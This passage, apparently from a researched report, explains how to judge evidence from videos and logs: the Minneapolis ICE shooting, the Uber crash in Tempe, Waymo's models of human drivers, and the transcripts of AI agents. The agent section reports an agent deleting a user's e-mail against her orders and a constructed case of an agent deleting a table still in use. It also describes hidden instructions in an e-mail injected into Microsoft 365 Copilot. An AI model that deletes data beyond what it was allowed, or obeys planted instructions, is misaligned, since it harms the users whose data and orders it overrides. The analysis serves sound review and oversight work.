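| Bystander, closer to the SUV | Ross is not run over; he moves aside and fires at least two shots from beside the car | Whether the SUV touched him |
| Ross's phone | Good turns the steering wheel to the right; Ross exclaims "whoa" before the shots | How he and the car made contact, and where he was looking |

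Together, the videos contradict the claim that Good ran Ross over. Ross stayed on his feet and walked around the scene for more than a minute afterward. It is less clear whether the SUV touched him. Reuters found that Ross and the car appear to make contact in the phone video but could not determine exactly how. The phone had swung up toward the sky, so it didn't film any contact.

The two news analyses differ mainly in emphasis. The Post's headline put Ross outside the vehicle's path when he fired. Reuters found that he was standing in front of the moving car when he drew his gun, and that he opened fire one second later as it moved past him. The first shot went through the windshield and the other two into the driver's side. Both accounts can be accurate, but someone who reads only the Post's headline may not realize that Ross drew his gun while the car was coming toward him.

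None of the cameras recorded what Ross perceived. His phone comes closest, but it was in his hand and would have filmed the steering wheel whether or not he was looking there. The video is good evidence that he could have had a view of the wheel, but it doesn't establish that he noticed it turning or understood in time that the car would miss him. John Black, a former law enforcement officer who specializes in decision-making, told FactCheck.org that investigators would have to examine whether he could have.

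Good's perception is just as uncertain. Vice President JD Vance said she was trying to ram Ross, which assumes she knew he was in front of her. In the seconds before she pulled forward, another agent was at her window, and no published video shows where she was looking when her car started to move toward Ross.

Ross's defenders can point out that a car was moving toward him at close range when he drew. He may have noticed the hood coming at him before he noticed which way the wheels were turned. Ashley Heiberger, a use-of-force expert, told Reuters that even the two shots from the side were not automatically inappropriate, because an officer has to perceive that a threat is over before he can stop shooting. All three shots came in less than a second, so this is plausible, but it can excuse only the later shots, and only if the first was justified.

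Ross's critics look at a longer stretch of time. Geoffrey Alpert, a criminologist, questioned why Ross would place himself in front of a moving car, and said this could be an example of "officer-created jeopardy", in which an officer's choice of position leads to the use of force. The car was also turning away, and Ross got out of its way. Good's family alleges in its complaint that Ross stepped toward the car before firing through the windshield, according to ABC News' *Family of Renee Good sues US government over fatal ICE shooting* (2026).

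Seth Stoughton, a law professor who studies policing, told FactCheck.org that investigators would probably ask whether Ross put himself in the car's path unnecessarily, whether a reasonable officer in his position would have perceived a threat of death or serious injury, and whether he could have stepped aside. Investigators can answer the second question without knowing what Ross was thinking, because it concerns what was detectable from where he stood. They can use the synchronized videos, the bullets' paths and the car itself to work out what an officer there could have seen, and for how long.

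Better evidence may not end the disagreement. Stoughton attributes much of it to motivated reasoning, the tendency to interpret information in ways that fit one's identity and worldview. People who agree about where Ross stood can still disagree about whether he was in danger, or whether the danger justified shooting.

In January the deputy attorney general, Todd Blanche, said the Justice Department would not open a criminal investigation of Ross, and that anyone could see from the videos that Good had attacked him with her car. Federal agencies withheld evidence from Minnesota's investigators for about six months. ABC News' *Minnesota prosecutors obtain long withheld evidence in protest shooting deaths* (2026) reports that state prosecutors obtained it in July, including Good's car and hard drives with hours of body-camera video. Nobody faced charges over her death at that point.

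Blume (2026, *ICE shootings*) reported that the agents involved were still under state investigation in August, and on October 1 described the investigations as "far from over" (Blume, 2026, *Minneapolis ICE shootings*). Good's family filed two federal lawsuits that day, one seeking wrongful-death damages from the US government and the other naming Ross, Noem and other officials. Conclusions drawn from the public videos alone are provisional because the body-camera footage could fill some of the gaps in the table.

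### Slow motion and intent

Frame-by-frame analysis was the right way to work out where Ross was when he drew and when he fired, but it also lets viewers spend minutes on a decision that took him about a second. Viewers also know how the event ended, so they judge the outcome when they mean to judge the decision, a related problem that Black calls "outcome bias".

Caruso, Burns and Converse measured how playback speed affects judgments of intent in *Slow motion increases perceived intent* (2016). In four experiments, 1,610 participants watched surveillance footage of a real murder or broadcast replays of violent contact in professional football, some at normal speed and others in slow motion. Of those who saw the murder at normal speed, 77.3 percent judged the act intentional, compared with 86.2 percent of those who saw it in slow motion.

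A gap of nine percentage points looks modest, but it grows when 12 jurors have to agree. The researchers simulated 1,000 juries for each speed and counted those whose members all judged the act intentional from the start. There were 39 at normal speed and 150 in slow motion. A rough calculation shows why the difference is so large. If each juror decides independently, the chance that all 12 agree is the individual chance multiplied by itself 12 times:

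Normal speed: 0.773¹² ≈ 0.046, or about 46 juries in 1,000

Slow motion: 0.862¹² ≈ 0.168, or about 168 juries in 1,000

These figures show how a small shift in individual judgments can make a jury much more likely to start out unanimous. They don't predict verdicts, because real jurors talk to one another and change their minds.

The bias arose partly because slow motion made viewers feel that the actor had more time to act. It persisted even when they knew how much time had really passed, so an on-screen clock does not solve the problem, though lawyers might assume that it does.

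In four more experiments, with 2,737 participants, Caruso and colleagues let people see both speeds, which reduced the bias but did not remove it. A judge who worries about a slow-motion exhibit can require the lawyers to play the video at normal speed too. This is worth doing, but jurors may still have a stronger impression of intent than if they had never seen the slow version.

The experiments don't prove that people who watch at normal speed judge intent correctly. The man in the murder video may well have meant to kill, in which case slow motion led more viewers to the right answer. But he had the same amount of time to decide in both versions. If viewers see more intent because the event felt longer, they are responding to the playback speed and not to anything he did.

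In the Minneapolis footage, two people's intentions are in dispute. Slow motion could make both Ross's decision to shoot and Good's decision to drive forward look more deliberate. It therefore doesn't obviously favor either side, though a lawyer could use it to favor one by slowing down only the other person's actions.

### Animation, hindsight and the propensity effect

When no camera had a useful view, experts often use recorded data to prepare a reconstruction, which can be an animation, annotated playback or simulation. The annotated video in the Tesla case was one. Reconstructions can make a complicated accident much easier to understand, but they can also make it look more predictable than it was.

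Viewers of accident videos are prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more foreseeable once it is known. In *The Propensity Effect* (2006), Roese, Fessel and colleagues studied how animation affects this bias by presenting traffic accidents to participants as either computer animations or text with diagrams. Some participants learned how the event ended, while others got only the part before the accident. Both groups then judged how likely the accident had been.

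Participants who knew the outcome rated it as more likely, as hindsight bias predicts. With animation, the bias was more than twice as large as with text and diagrams. A jury that watches an animation of a crash may therefore be much too confident that the driver should have foreseen it, even if every position and speed shown is correct.

The researchers also found that the bias reversed when an animation stopped just before the collision. Viewers who hadn't seen the ending rated the collision as more likely than viewers who had. The researchers called this the propensity effect, and it occurred only with animations that stopped close to the accident. Moving objects give a strong sense of where they are heading, so someone who sees a truck drifting into a car's lane can feel that a crash is certain even if the driver still has room to swerve.

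Because of the propensity effect, an animation that stops right before impact may make the crash seem almost inevitable from the motion alone. Viewers who know nothing about the case aren't influenced by hindsight, but they could rate the crash as even more likely than people who know what happened do. A reviewer who shows them the clip has to end it early enough that several outcomes still look possible.

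An animation also requires choices that the data doesn't settle. The animator decides where to put the virtual camera, and a view from above can show two vehicles on converging paths when neither driver could see the other. Software fills in the movement between an event data recorder's readings, and viewers can't tell the measured points from the filled-in ones unless the animator marks them.

### Viewing the footage fairly

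Reviewers can reduce these biases by controlling who watches the footage and in what order, though some precautions have stronger evidence than others.

| Precaution | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Show the video at normal speed as well as in slow motion | Experiments found that this reduces the intent bias but doesn't remove it |
| Tell viewers how much time really passed | Experiments found that the bias persists |
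| Use viewers who don't know the outcome | Experiments found that knowing the outcome raises estimates of its likelihood, but a clip that ends too late can raise them even more |
| Have viewers write down a judgment before any replay | Sensible in principle, but the slow-motion and animation experiments did not isolate its effect |

A viewer's first viewing is the most valuable because nobody can repeat it. Kayfetz's precautions for jurors, such as playing clips at normal speed, leaving out arrows and including some clips without a collision, suit this viewing well. Ideally, the viewer also doesn't know how the event ended, and the clip stops well before that point.

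The viewer then writes down what they noticed, when they noticed it and how likely they thought each outcome was. Forensic laboratories similarly have examiners describe a fingerprint from a crime scene before seeing the suspect's. A written first judgment can be wrong, and people may defend it out of pride, but it lets the reviewer see when a viewer later changes their mind and ask why. The viewer may have learned a fact from a replay, such as that the car's wheels were turning before the first shot. But if they just feel, after five slow replays, that the agent had plenty of time, the playback speed may have influenced them.

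A reviewer may be unable to find viewers who don't already know the outcome of a notorious incident. Few American adults could watch the Minneapolis videos without knowing that Good died. The reviewer can still give different people narrower tasks. For example, one person can measure the distance between Ross and the car in each frame without being asked whether Ross was right to shoot.

Slow motion suits tasks like that because the order of events doesn't depend on how long they seem to take. But at 30 frames per second, a car moving at 10 mph travels about six inches between frames, so a brief touch might not appear in any frame. The reviewer should slow the video by holding each recorded frame on the screen for longer. Software that smooths slow motion often generates extra frames, which are no better as evidence than the generated pixels in *Puloka*.

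Several videos together can establish a sequence of events that no single video shows, if the reviewer lines them up correctly. Gunshots are useful for this because nearby phones all record them. But sound takes about 0.09 seconds to travel 100 feet, so in a video recorded from that distance, the sound of each shot lags the picture by almost three frames. A reviewer who ignores the delay could misjudge the car's position when Ross fired by several inches, or even a foot or more.

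## Reading what a vehicle's log says it detected

The dashcam video from Tempe suggested that nobody could have avoided Elaine Herzberg. Two months later, the NTSB released its first findings from the Uber car's data, and some news reports exaggerated in the other direction. According to KQED's *Safety Agency*, the car had "spotted the woman about six seconds before hitting her". The headline of Fortune's *Uber Self-Driving Car Saw Pedestrian But Still Didn’t Stop in Fatal Crash* (2018) gave the same impression.

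The car's sensors had registered something that early. But the software never identified it as a pedestrian, and it predicted a collision only about a second before impact. To tell these events apart in a log, a reviewer has to know how the system produced each entry.

### From raw returns to a braking command

A driving system repeats roughly the same steps many times a second. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes Uber's version:

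1. Returns: A lidar unit on the roof and eight radars picked up reflections from surfaces around the car, and cameras recorded images. A single return gives the distance to a surface, but not what the surface belongs to.
2. Tracked objects: The software picked out objects and followed each one over time. Changes in an object's position gave its speed and heading.
3. Labels: The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", which meant unknown.
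4. Predicted paths: It worked out where the object might go next, using its earlier positions and a "goal" that depended on the label. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, normally got the goal of driving along that lane.
5. Actions: If a predicted path crossed the car's own, the software changed its route or speed.

A log can keep the output of any of these steps. The list of objects and labels takes up far less space than the raw returns, so it is often easier to obtain. The list shows how the software responded to what it registered, but only the raw returns can show what it missed. Uber kept the sensor data from Tempe and later ran it through newer software.

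Uber's software also had rules that a reader couldn't guess from the labels. When an object's label changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions to predict its path. It treated anything labeled "other" as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but could still predict that they would cross if it kept the label "pedestrian" long enough to measure their movement.

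### The last six seconds in Tempe

The NTSB used the car's data to make a timeline, shortened here:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | None |
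| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it to the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognizes an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and estimated her speed, but the software labeled her a vehicle. Lidar first detected her 0.4 seconds later, when she was about 324 feet away. The software treated the lidar detection as a new object, so it had only one position and could not calculate a speed from it.

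The label changed to "vehicle" at 4.2 seconds, so the software started again without a history. By 3.9 seconds it had kept the label long enough to use some history, but it predicted that the vehicle would drive along its lane, and Herzberg was walking across the lane. Over the next second the label switched several times, and each switch discarded the history again. "Bicycle" was closer to the truth, but the software predicted that a bicycle would ride along the lane too.

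At 1.5 seconds the label went back to "other", and the software planned to steer to the right of a stationary object. Herzberg was walking from left to right, so the plan would have taken the car toward where she was heading. The plan remained usable for only two more data points.

The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, avoiding it required harder or more sudden braking than Uber's limits allowed. Uber had programmed the car to hold back its braking for one second in such emergencies, a feature it called action suppression. Uber was worried about false alarms and wanted to give the software time to check the hazard, or the operator time to take over. But the car did not alert Vasquez when that second began.

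When the second ended, the car still couldn't avoid Herzberg within its limits. Uber had not designed it to brake at full force just to make a collision less severe, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.18 seconds after the alert, too soon to be a reaction to it. She had looked up about 0.8 seconds before the alert, so she was probably reacting to the sight of Herzberg.

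The car slowed from 44.6 mph at 2.5 seconds before impact to 43.8 mph at 1.5 seconds for a right turn at the next intersection, which the software had planned 3.6 seconds before impact. This part of the log can also be misread, because the slowing looks like a response to Herzberg.

### When the prediction came too late

The timeline shows what the software predicted, but not how much earlier it needed to predict it. Uber's braking limits make it possible to estimate that. The software could brake at up to 7 meters per second squared, or 0.71 g, and could increase its braking by at most 5 meters per second squared each second. At 44 mph, or 19.7 meters per second, a full stop works out as follows:

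Time to reach full braking = 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds

Distance covered in that time = 19.7 × 1.4 − 5 × 1.4³ ÷ 6 ≈ 25 meters

Speed left = 19.7 − 5 × 1.4² ÷ 2 = 14.8 meters per second

Distance from there to a stop = 14.8² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 16 meters

The total is about 41 meters (134 feet), which the car would cover in 2.1 seconds at its original speed. To stop in time, the software therefore had to predict the collision at least 2.1 seconds before impact, and its prediction came 0.9 seconds too late. Slightly less warning would have been enough if slowing down had given Herzberg time to walk clear.

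The car still had time to stop 2.5 seconds before impact. Its system had detected, located and labelled an object, but wrongly predicted that the object would travel along the next lane. That error matters more than whether radar first registered Herzberg at 5.6 seconds or at 5.

"The car saw her 5.6 seconds before" is therefore true only if "saw" means "detected." The software recognized a hazard 1.2 seconds before impact and never recognized Herzberg as a pedestrian. The earlier time is still important evidence about Uber's engineering, because it shows that the sensors detected her early enough for better software to have stopped the car.

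In the video from the system's own forward camera, Herzberg becomes visible about two seconds before impact, 3.6 seconds after the radar registered her. The car covered more than 230 feet in between. Radar and lidar don't need street lighting because they send out their own signals, and in the timeline, the early labels come from those sensors. A reviewer who had only the camera footage would conclude that the system had far less warning than it did.

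Pictures made from a log can mislead too. The Drive's *Autonomous Uber Car Detected Pedestrian Six Seconds Before Fatal Impact, NTSB Says* published a frame from Uber's data playback, captioned as what the system "saw" 1.3 seconds before the crash. According to the NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, yellow bands in the frame mark distance, orange lines mark the centers of the lanes and a purple area shows the car's path. Such graphics help people understand the data, but a viewer can recognize a woman with a bicycle in the playback, which the software did not do.

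### Where the timeline came from

Uber supplied the data and the playback the NTSB had asked for. Investigators then examined the sensor output to make the timeline. The group responsible for this part of the investigation consisted of an NTSB investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving unit and a director from Volvo. Investigators need help from people who know the equipment, but here those people worked for companies with a stake in the findings.

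Volvo's standard control modules recorded between 8 and 15 seconds around the impact, and the NTSB found that their data on the car's motion agreed with Uber's. This is good evidence for the speeds in the timeline, but it cannot confirm the labels or predicted paths. Volvo's driver-assistance module recorded nothing, because its functions were off while Uber's system was driving. The labels depend on Uber's data alone, but Uber is unlikely to have invented them because they make its software look bad.

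Even an independent module can produce a misleading entry. Another Volvo system registered a possible road departure 1.7 seconds after impact and tightened the driver's seat belt. Investigators concluded from the timing that the car's second contact with Herzberg had triggered it. The entry was named after the event the system was built to detect, even though a different event had triggered it.

The NTSB also revised its own account. Its preliminary report put the first detection at "about 6 seconds" before impact, which the final report changed to 5.6 seconds. The decision that emergency braking was needed moved from 1.3 to 1.2 seconds before impact, and the first label changed from "unknown object" to "vehicle". The changes are small, but at that speed the car travelled more than six feet in a tenth of a second. A reviewer should use the latest version, since news stories from May 2018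 still carry the early figures.

### Running the crash again with different software

A log shows what one system did. To find out whether a better system could have detected the hazard, engineers can rerun the crash with something changed.

After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when the object's label changed, removed action suppression, and let braking build up four times as fast. It then ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the revised software. Uber reported that this version correctly classified Herzberg at about 88 meters (289 feet), 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

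The test used the returns from that night, so it is fairly direct evidence that they contained enough information to recognize her. But Uber ran the test itself, on software it had changed after studying the crash. A system can also recognize more real hazards by raising more false alarms. Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

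Volvo simulated what would have happened if Uber had left the car's standard collision-avoidance system on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with different walking speeds and crossing angles. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked by itself at 1.4 seconds. With no response from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

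These results depend on generous assumptions. The simulated sensors worked perfectly, and the system recognized Herzberg as soon as she was fully within the radar's range and the camera's view, 164 feet away. The car would reach her about 2.5 seconds later, but in the real recordings she is not visible until about two seconds before impact. Volvo's camera might have done better than the ones that made those recordings, but it is doubtful that sensors would work perfectly on a person in a dark coat at night. The automatic braking is more plausible than the warning because it came after she became visible on video.

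In the 17 successful runs, the car slowed enough for Herzberg to walk out of its way. The simulation assumed she kept walking straight at a constant speed. In the video of the crash, she looks over her shoulder toward the car about a second before impact, and a person who sees a car coming may stop or speed up.

The speed of less than 10 mph in the three remaining runs is hard to reconcile with the system's stated limits. According to the NTSB, the system could reduce the car's speed by up to 28 mph for a pedestrian and 30 mph for a cyclist. The car was going a little under 44 mph at the time, so even a 30 mph reduction would leave it going about 14 mph. The system's pedestrian function also worked only up to 43 mph. A reviewer should ask Volvo whether the simulation applied those limits.

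The simulation still supports the NTSB's finding that Uber removed a layer of protection when it turned the system off. It is weaker evidence for the 17-in-20 figure, because the 20 variations weren't a random sample of what might have happened. Volvo also had an interest in showing that its standard equipment worked.

### Waymo's attentive human

Companies also use simulations to compare their cars with human drivers. Waymo did this after the Santa Monica collision, in which it says its car hit the girl at under 6 mph. In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), Waymo said that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to its "peer-reviewed model".

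The statement doesn't name the model, but the description fits one that Waymo calls NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict." *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) acknowledges that no real driver performs at this level all the time, because everyone occasionally looks away from the road. In that respect, the comparison favors humans. Waymo (2022) reported that NIEON avoided 62.5 percent of the crashes in a set of simulations, while Waymo's own system avoided 75 percent.

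Any such model needs a moment when the hazard became perceivable. In a traditional reconstruction, the investigator picks a "time zero" and adds a reaction time, such as the 1.5 seconds used for Tempe above. *Predicting Driver Emergency Response Onset using Time-to-Impact* (2022) notes that it can be hard to identify when a driver first detected a hazard. According to *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023), real traffic often has no clear event to use as time zero. For example, a driver may watch a pedestrian at the curb for ten seconds before the pedestrian does anything that calls for braking.

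NIEON starts the clock at the first surprising evidence, when something the driver can see conflicts with what they would normally expect. An analyst marks that moment on the recording, and then marks when the danger has become clear. The time between the two marks is the ramp-up time. Waymo's researchers measured how it affected response time in 36 rear-end crashes and near crashes involving attentive drivers, and fitted a straight line:

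Response time = 0.63 + 0.47 × ramp-up time

The modeled driver responds in 0.63 seconds if the danger is clear at once, and in 1.57 seconds if the danger takes two seconds to become clear. This is more realistic than giving every driver the same reaction time, but the result depends on where the analyst puts the marks.

In Santa Monica, a human who started braking about a quarter of a second earlier than in Waymo's model would have done as well as the Waymo car, assuming both braked at 0.92 g, the figure police measured for the Volvo in Tempe. At that rate, slowing from 17 to 14 mph, as the modeled human does, takes 3.4 feet, and slowing from 17 to 6 mph, as the Waymo car did, takes 9.2 feet. A car at 17 mph covers the 5.8-foot difference in 0.23 seconds. If the human braked more gently, at 0.7 g, they would have to start about 0.3 seconds earlier than in the model.

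Analysts can disagree by about that much. When Waymo's researchers built the rear-end model, two people marked each video separately and discussed only disagreements of at least 0.3 seconds. For smaller disagreements, one of them chose the final value. Such differences may average out over many crashes, but not when a company applies the model to a single crash.

An analyst could put the first mark in several places in the Santa Monica case. The girl's head might have been visible through the Suburban's windows, or her feet beneath it, before she stepped out from behind it. A sensor on the roof or near the bumper can also have a line of sight to her earlier or later than a person in the driver's seat.

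According to *Collision Avoidance Testing*, Waymo can also make its modeled human respond faster or slower by changing the constant in the equation. It uses faster responses for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles, which makes the test harder for its own cars. Outsiders need the exact constant to reproduce the 14 mph figure. The rear-end equation may not be a good substitute, because people respond differently to different conflicts. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026), for instance, describes drivers who see an oncoming car and wait before they act.

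### What the comparison leaves out

The 14 mph figure is also based on the assumption that the human got into the same situation as the Waymo car. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026), which applies NIEON to reconstructed fatal crashes, distinguishes avoiding a conflict from responding to one that has begun, and NIEON covers only the response.

In Santa Monica, the car's approach may have mattered just as much. The NTSB places the crash in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. NHTSA noted that it was drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, and opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough. A driver who expected children to appear between the cars might have been driving slower than 17 mph.

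A small reduction could have been enough. Braking distance depends on the square of the speed, so the car's braking before contact can be written as:

17² − 6² = 253, which is about 15.9²

A car that started braking at the same point, and just as hard, would therefore have stopped before reaching the girl if it had been going slower than about 16 mph. So the starting speed Waymo chose for the human could decide the result. This doesn't prove that a careful human would have avoided her, because many people would have driven faster than 17 mph on that street, and a slower car would have reached her path at a different time.

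In June, Waymo (2026) announced a newer model, ReD (Reference Driver), developed with the Delft University of Technology. ReD can simulate a driver who anticipates danger and slows down early, and it doesn't need people to mark the recordings by hand. That removes one source of disagreement, but the result still depends on what the model's developers assume a competent driver would expect. An earlier paper on the approach, *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), compared the model in detail with human drivers in two simulator scenarios, one with an oncoming vehicle crossing into the driver's lane and one with a turning vehicle that failed to yield. Neither scenario tested a child stepping out from behind an SUV.

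Waymo has made ReD's research code available for non-commercial use, so outside researchers can examine how it works. To check the Santa Monica claim, they would also need the inputs:

- The car's speed, position and braking over the last few seconds.
- The moment at which Waymo assumed a human could first see the girl, and from what eye position.
- The response time and braking force it gave the human.
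- The range of impact speeds that results from reasonable changes to those inputs.

Investigators can use the school's surveillance camera to check independently when the girl came out from behind the Suburban. They could measure the street, place the vehicles where the videos show them, and calculate when she came into view from the driver's seat and from each sensor. Waymo's claim that it detected her "immediately" is also easier to test this way than from the company's log alone.

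A system that is safer on average can still respond badly in a particular crash, so Waymo's overall safety record can't settle the matter. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) cites the company's research on more than 220 million driverless miles, which found 93 percent fewer crashes with pedestrian injuries. Axios adds that companies report their data differently, so there is no common standard for comparing such claims.

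### Questions for a detection log

1. What threshold did a detection have to pass? Detection software commonly gives each possible object a confidence score and discards those below a cutoff. If the log keeps only what passed, a reviewer can't distinguish a weak detection from none at all. The raw returns, or a list of rejected candidates, can fill that gap.
2. How often did the system take a sample? The Tempe data points seem to be about a tenth of a second apart, and the car covered about 6.5 feet between them. An event could have happened at any time since the previous sample.
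3. Which clock timed the entry, and at what step? A timestamp might mark when a sensor received the signal, when the software finished processing it, or when the computer wrote the entry. In Tempe, a slight communication delay kept investigators from establishing whether the planned slowdown had started before Vasquez took the wheel.
4. Is this a new observation or an old value? The NTSB's timeline lists only changes, so each label and path stays in force until the next one. Some tracking software also keeps an object on its list briefly after the sensors lose it.
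5. Which version of the software was running? A later version may give different labels for the same returns. The reviewer should copy the version number from the system itself, since even the two NTSB reports appear to print the last character differently, as a one and as a letter.
6. Who made the playback, and what did they add? The reviewer should ask for the data behind it, a version without added graphics, and an explanation of any smoothing between data points. If the playback shows a box around a person, the reviewer should also ask whether the software drew that box during the drive or someone added it afterward.

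## Agent logs and transcripts: what a language model was actually given

At each step, a language model receives a finite amount of text and sometimes images. This input is much easier to record than everything a driver or a car's sensors could have picked up from a street, which nobody can store in full. But reviewers usually read a transcript of the conversation and tool results, formatted for people, which can include material the model didn't receive or omit material it did. Before concluding that a model disobeyed an instruction or missed a warning, a reviewer has to confirm that the text was in the model's context at that step.

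### How a scaffold builds the context

A language model generally keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the scaffold has to supply everything again each time. A typical scaffold goes through these steps before each call:

1. It starts with the developer's standing instructions and a description of each tool.
2. It adds stored material, such as notes about the user from earlier conversations or instruction files from the project folder.
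3. It adds the conversation so far, or a summary if the conversation has grown too long.
4. It adds the latest tool results, often cut to a maximum length.
5. It converts all this into the format that the model's provider requires and sends it as a request.

The transcript often comes from a copy stored separately from the request sent to the model. A scaffold may save each message and tool result in full as it arrives, then shorten them when it builds the request. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that the inputs are spread across the test, the scaffold and the model's provider, so it can be hard to reconstruct exactly what an agent received. They were writing about researchers who test agents. Someone reviewing a commercial product usually has access to fewer of these sources.

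*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reviewed 164 scholarly works along with records from practitioners, and concluded that many apparent model failures start elsewhere in the system. This is a good reason to check the context first, though it doesn't establish how often the model causes them.

### A warning beyond the cut-off

In a constructed example, a company asks an agent to free up space in a database by deleting old tables. At step 14 the agent runs a program that lists the tables, with warnings about some. The output is 12,400 characters long, and the log stores all of it, but the scaffold passes only the first 8,000 characters of any tool output to the model. A warning that the billing system still uses the table "orders_2024" begins at character 9,150. At step 15 the agent deletes that table.

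The warning began 1,150 characters past the cut-off, so none of it reached the model. Because the log shows a clear warning immediately before the deletion, a reviewer may well conclude that the model ignored it, but the log proves only that the warning was present in the agent's environment.

The reviewer can check this even if nobody stored the context, because providers commonly report the size of each request in tokens, the chunks of text that a model processes. A token averages about four characters in English, so the full output would have added about 3,100 tokens to the request at step 15, and the shortened one about 2,000. Table names may use more tokens per character than ordinary prose, so the reviewer should count the tokens with the provider's tool.

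Whether the scaffold marked the cut also matters. If it added a note such as "4,400 characters omitted", the agent could have asked for the rest, and a reviewer can fairly criticize the agent for deleting tables after reading two-thirds of a report. Without a note, nothing in the context showed that the list was incomplete. In either case, the developer could raise the limit or have the program print its warnings first.

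Scaffolds shorten outputs in different ways. One may keep only the beginning, while another may keep both ends and drop the middle. A reviewer therefore needs the truncation rule from the scaffold version that was running at the time.

### Summaries, excerpts and pictures

Scaffolds also shorten the conversation itself through compaction, which Summer Yue blamed when her agent deleted e-mail against her orders. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives the rule that triggers it:

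Compact when: length of the history ≥ trigger fraction × context limit

For example, with a limit of 200,000 tokens and a trigger fraction of 0.8, the scaffold compacts the history once it reaches 160,000 tokens. From then on, the model receives the summary, while the user may still be able to scroll through every message.

Compaction seems especially likely to drop prohibitions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that in real sessions between users and agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Yet forcing compaction at different lengths barely changed the test scores of models with very large context limits. An agent can often reread the details of a coding task from files on disk, but a user's rule may exist only in the conversation. A developer who checks only whether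 agents finish their tasks could therefore miss that the rule was lost.

The sixfold ratio can't show whether a summary kept a particular rule, so the reviewer needs the summary itself. The reviewer also can't infer much from how another product works, because *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) found seven different compaction strategies among 13 open-source coding agents. Jarmak warns that when software rewrites a stored history in place, the removed text can't be recovered from it.

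A log may also list a web page or file that the agent found when the model received only an excerpt. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) gave agents search results containing a title, a web address and the first 40 words of the article, a format that widely used search tools follow. The agents could then open the full page with a second tool. A log that shows a search but no use of the second tool is poor evidence that the model received anything after the fortieth word. The reviewer should also save the text as the agent retrieved it, since the page may later change.

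Many systems shrink large images before passing them to the model, which can remove detail. If an agent takes a screenshot 4,000 pixels wide and the scaffold reduces it to 1,000, lettering 12 pixels high shrinks to three, too small to read. A reviewer who opens the original screenshot can then read a warning that the model could not. Storing the reduced image alongside the original would fix this.

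### Text that people don't see and models that change

The gaps described so far make a transcript show more than the model received, but hidden text can make it show less. In the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, an e-mail contained instructions that the model received but a person would not have noticed. Someone can hide text from human readers by making it the same color as the background, or by putting it in parts of a file that ordinary programs don't display. A reviewer should therefore examine both the raw text that the tool returned and the page as it looked on screen.

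Scaffolds also add text that the user doesn't see, usually for ordinary reasons. Hagar tested the effect of one such sentence on six models, which answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. Each question came with a fixed set of ten search results. In some trials, the scaffold placed a hidden message just before the question, such as a note that the user liked to read a particular publication. With the message, the chance that the publication was among the first three sources cited rose by 33 to 39 percentage points, depending on its political leaning. One model, GPT-6 Luna, cited a right-leaning publication among the first three in 8 percent of answers without the message and 58 percent with it. Someone who read only the visible conversation would find nothing to explain the choice of sources.

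A log can also be wrong about which model was running. A company can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name, and a scaffold may record the model it was supposed to use instead of the one that replied. *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (Bozoğlan, Gündoğdu and colleagues, 2026) describes a log header that named Ollama, a program for running models on a user's own computer. A more detailed record showed that those runs had gone to an outside company's service.

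This matters most when a reviewer tries to repeat the incident. Today's model heeding the warning is weak evidence about what an earlier version would have done. Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to include the exact model and system versions and settings such as the random seed, a number that helps reproduce a model's choices.

### Logging the context and the request

The most direct remedy is to store what the scaffold sends. Hagar's framework, TRACE (Transparent Research on Agent Contexts and Environments), does this for experiments. It runs on Pi, an open-source scaffold that has also powered OpenClaw, the agent Yue was using. TRACE logs the complete context before each model call and the request sent to the provider. It also records every tool call, every file change and every step that brought a stored note about the user into the context.

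Keeping both the context and the request is useful because a fault in the conversion between them could drop or reorder something. In the database example, the reviewer would search the request from step 15 for "orders_2024" and find that the warning isn't there. TRACE also records the model name the scaffold requested and the name the provider reported. The reported name is better evidence of which model ran, although the provider could report it incorrectly.

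Hagar designed TRACE for controlled experiments, not to reproduce commercial products, so investigators can't use it after an incident to recover what a commercial agent received. They can do so only if the product's developer had already turned on similar logging. Even then, a request log records only what the scaffold sent, and the provider may have added its own instructions.

Storage is a reasonable objection, since each request repeats most of the one before. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and each step adds 2,000 tokens. Storing every request in full takes:

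2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2,550,000 tokens

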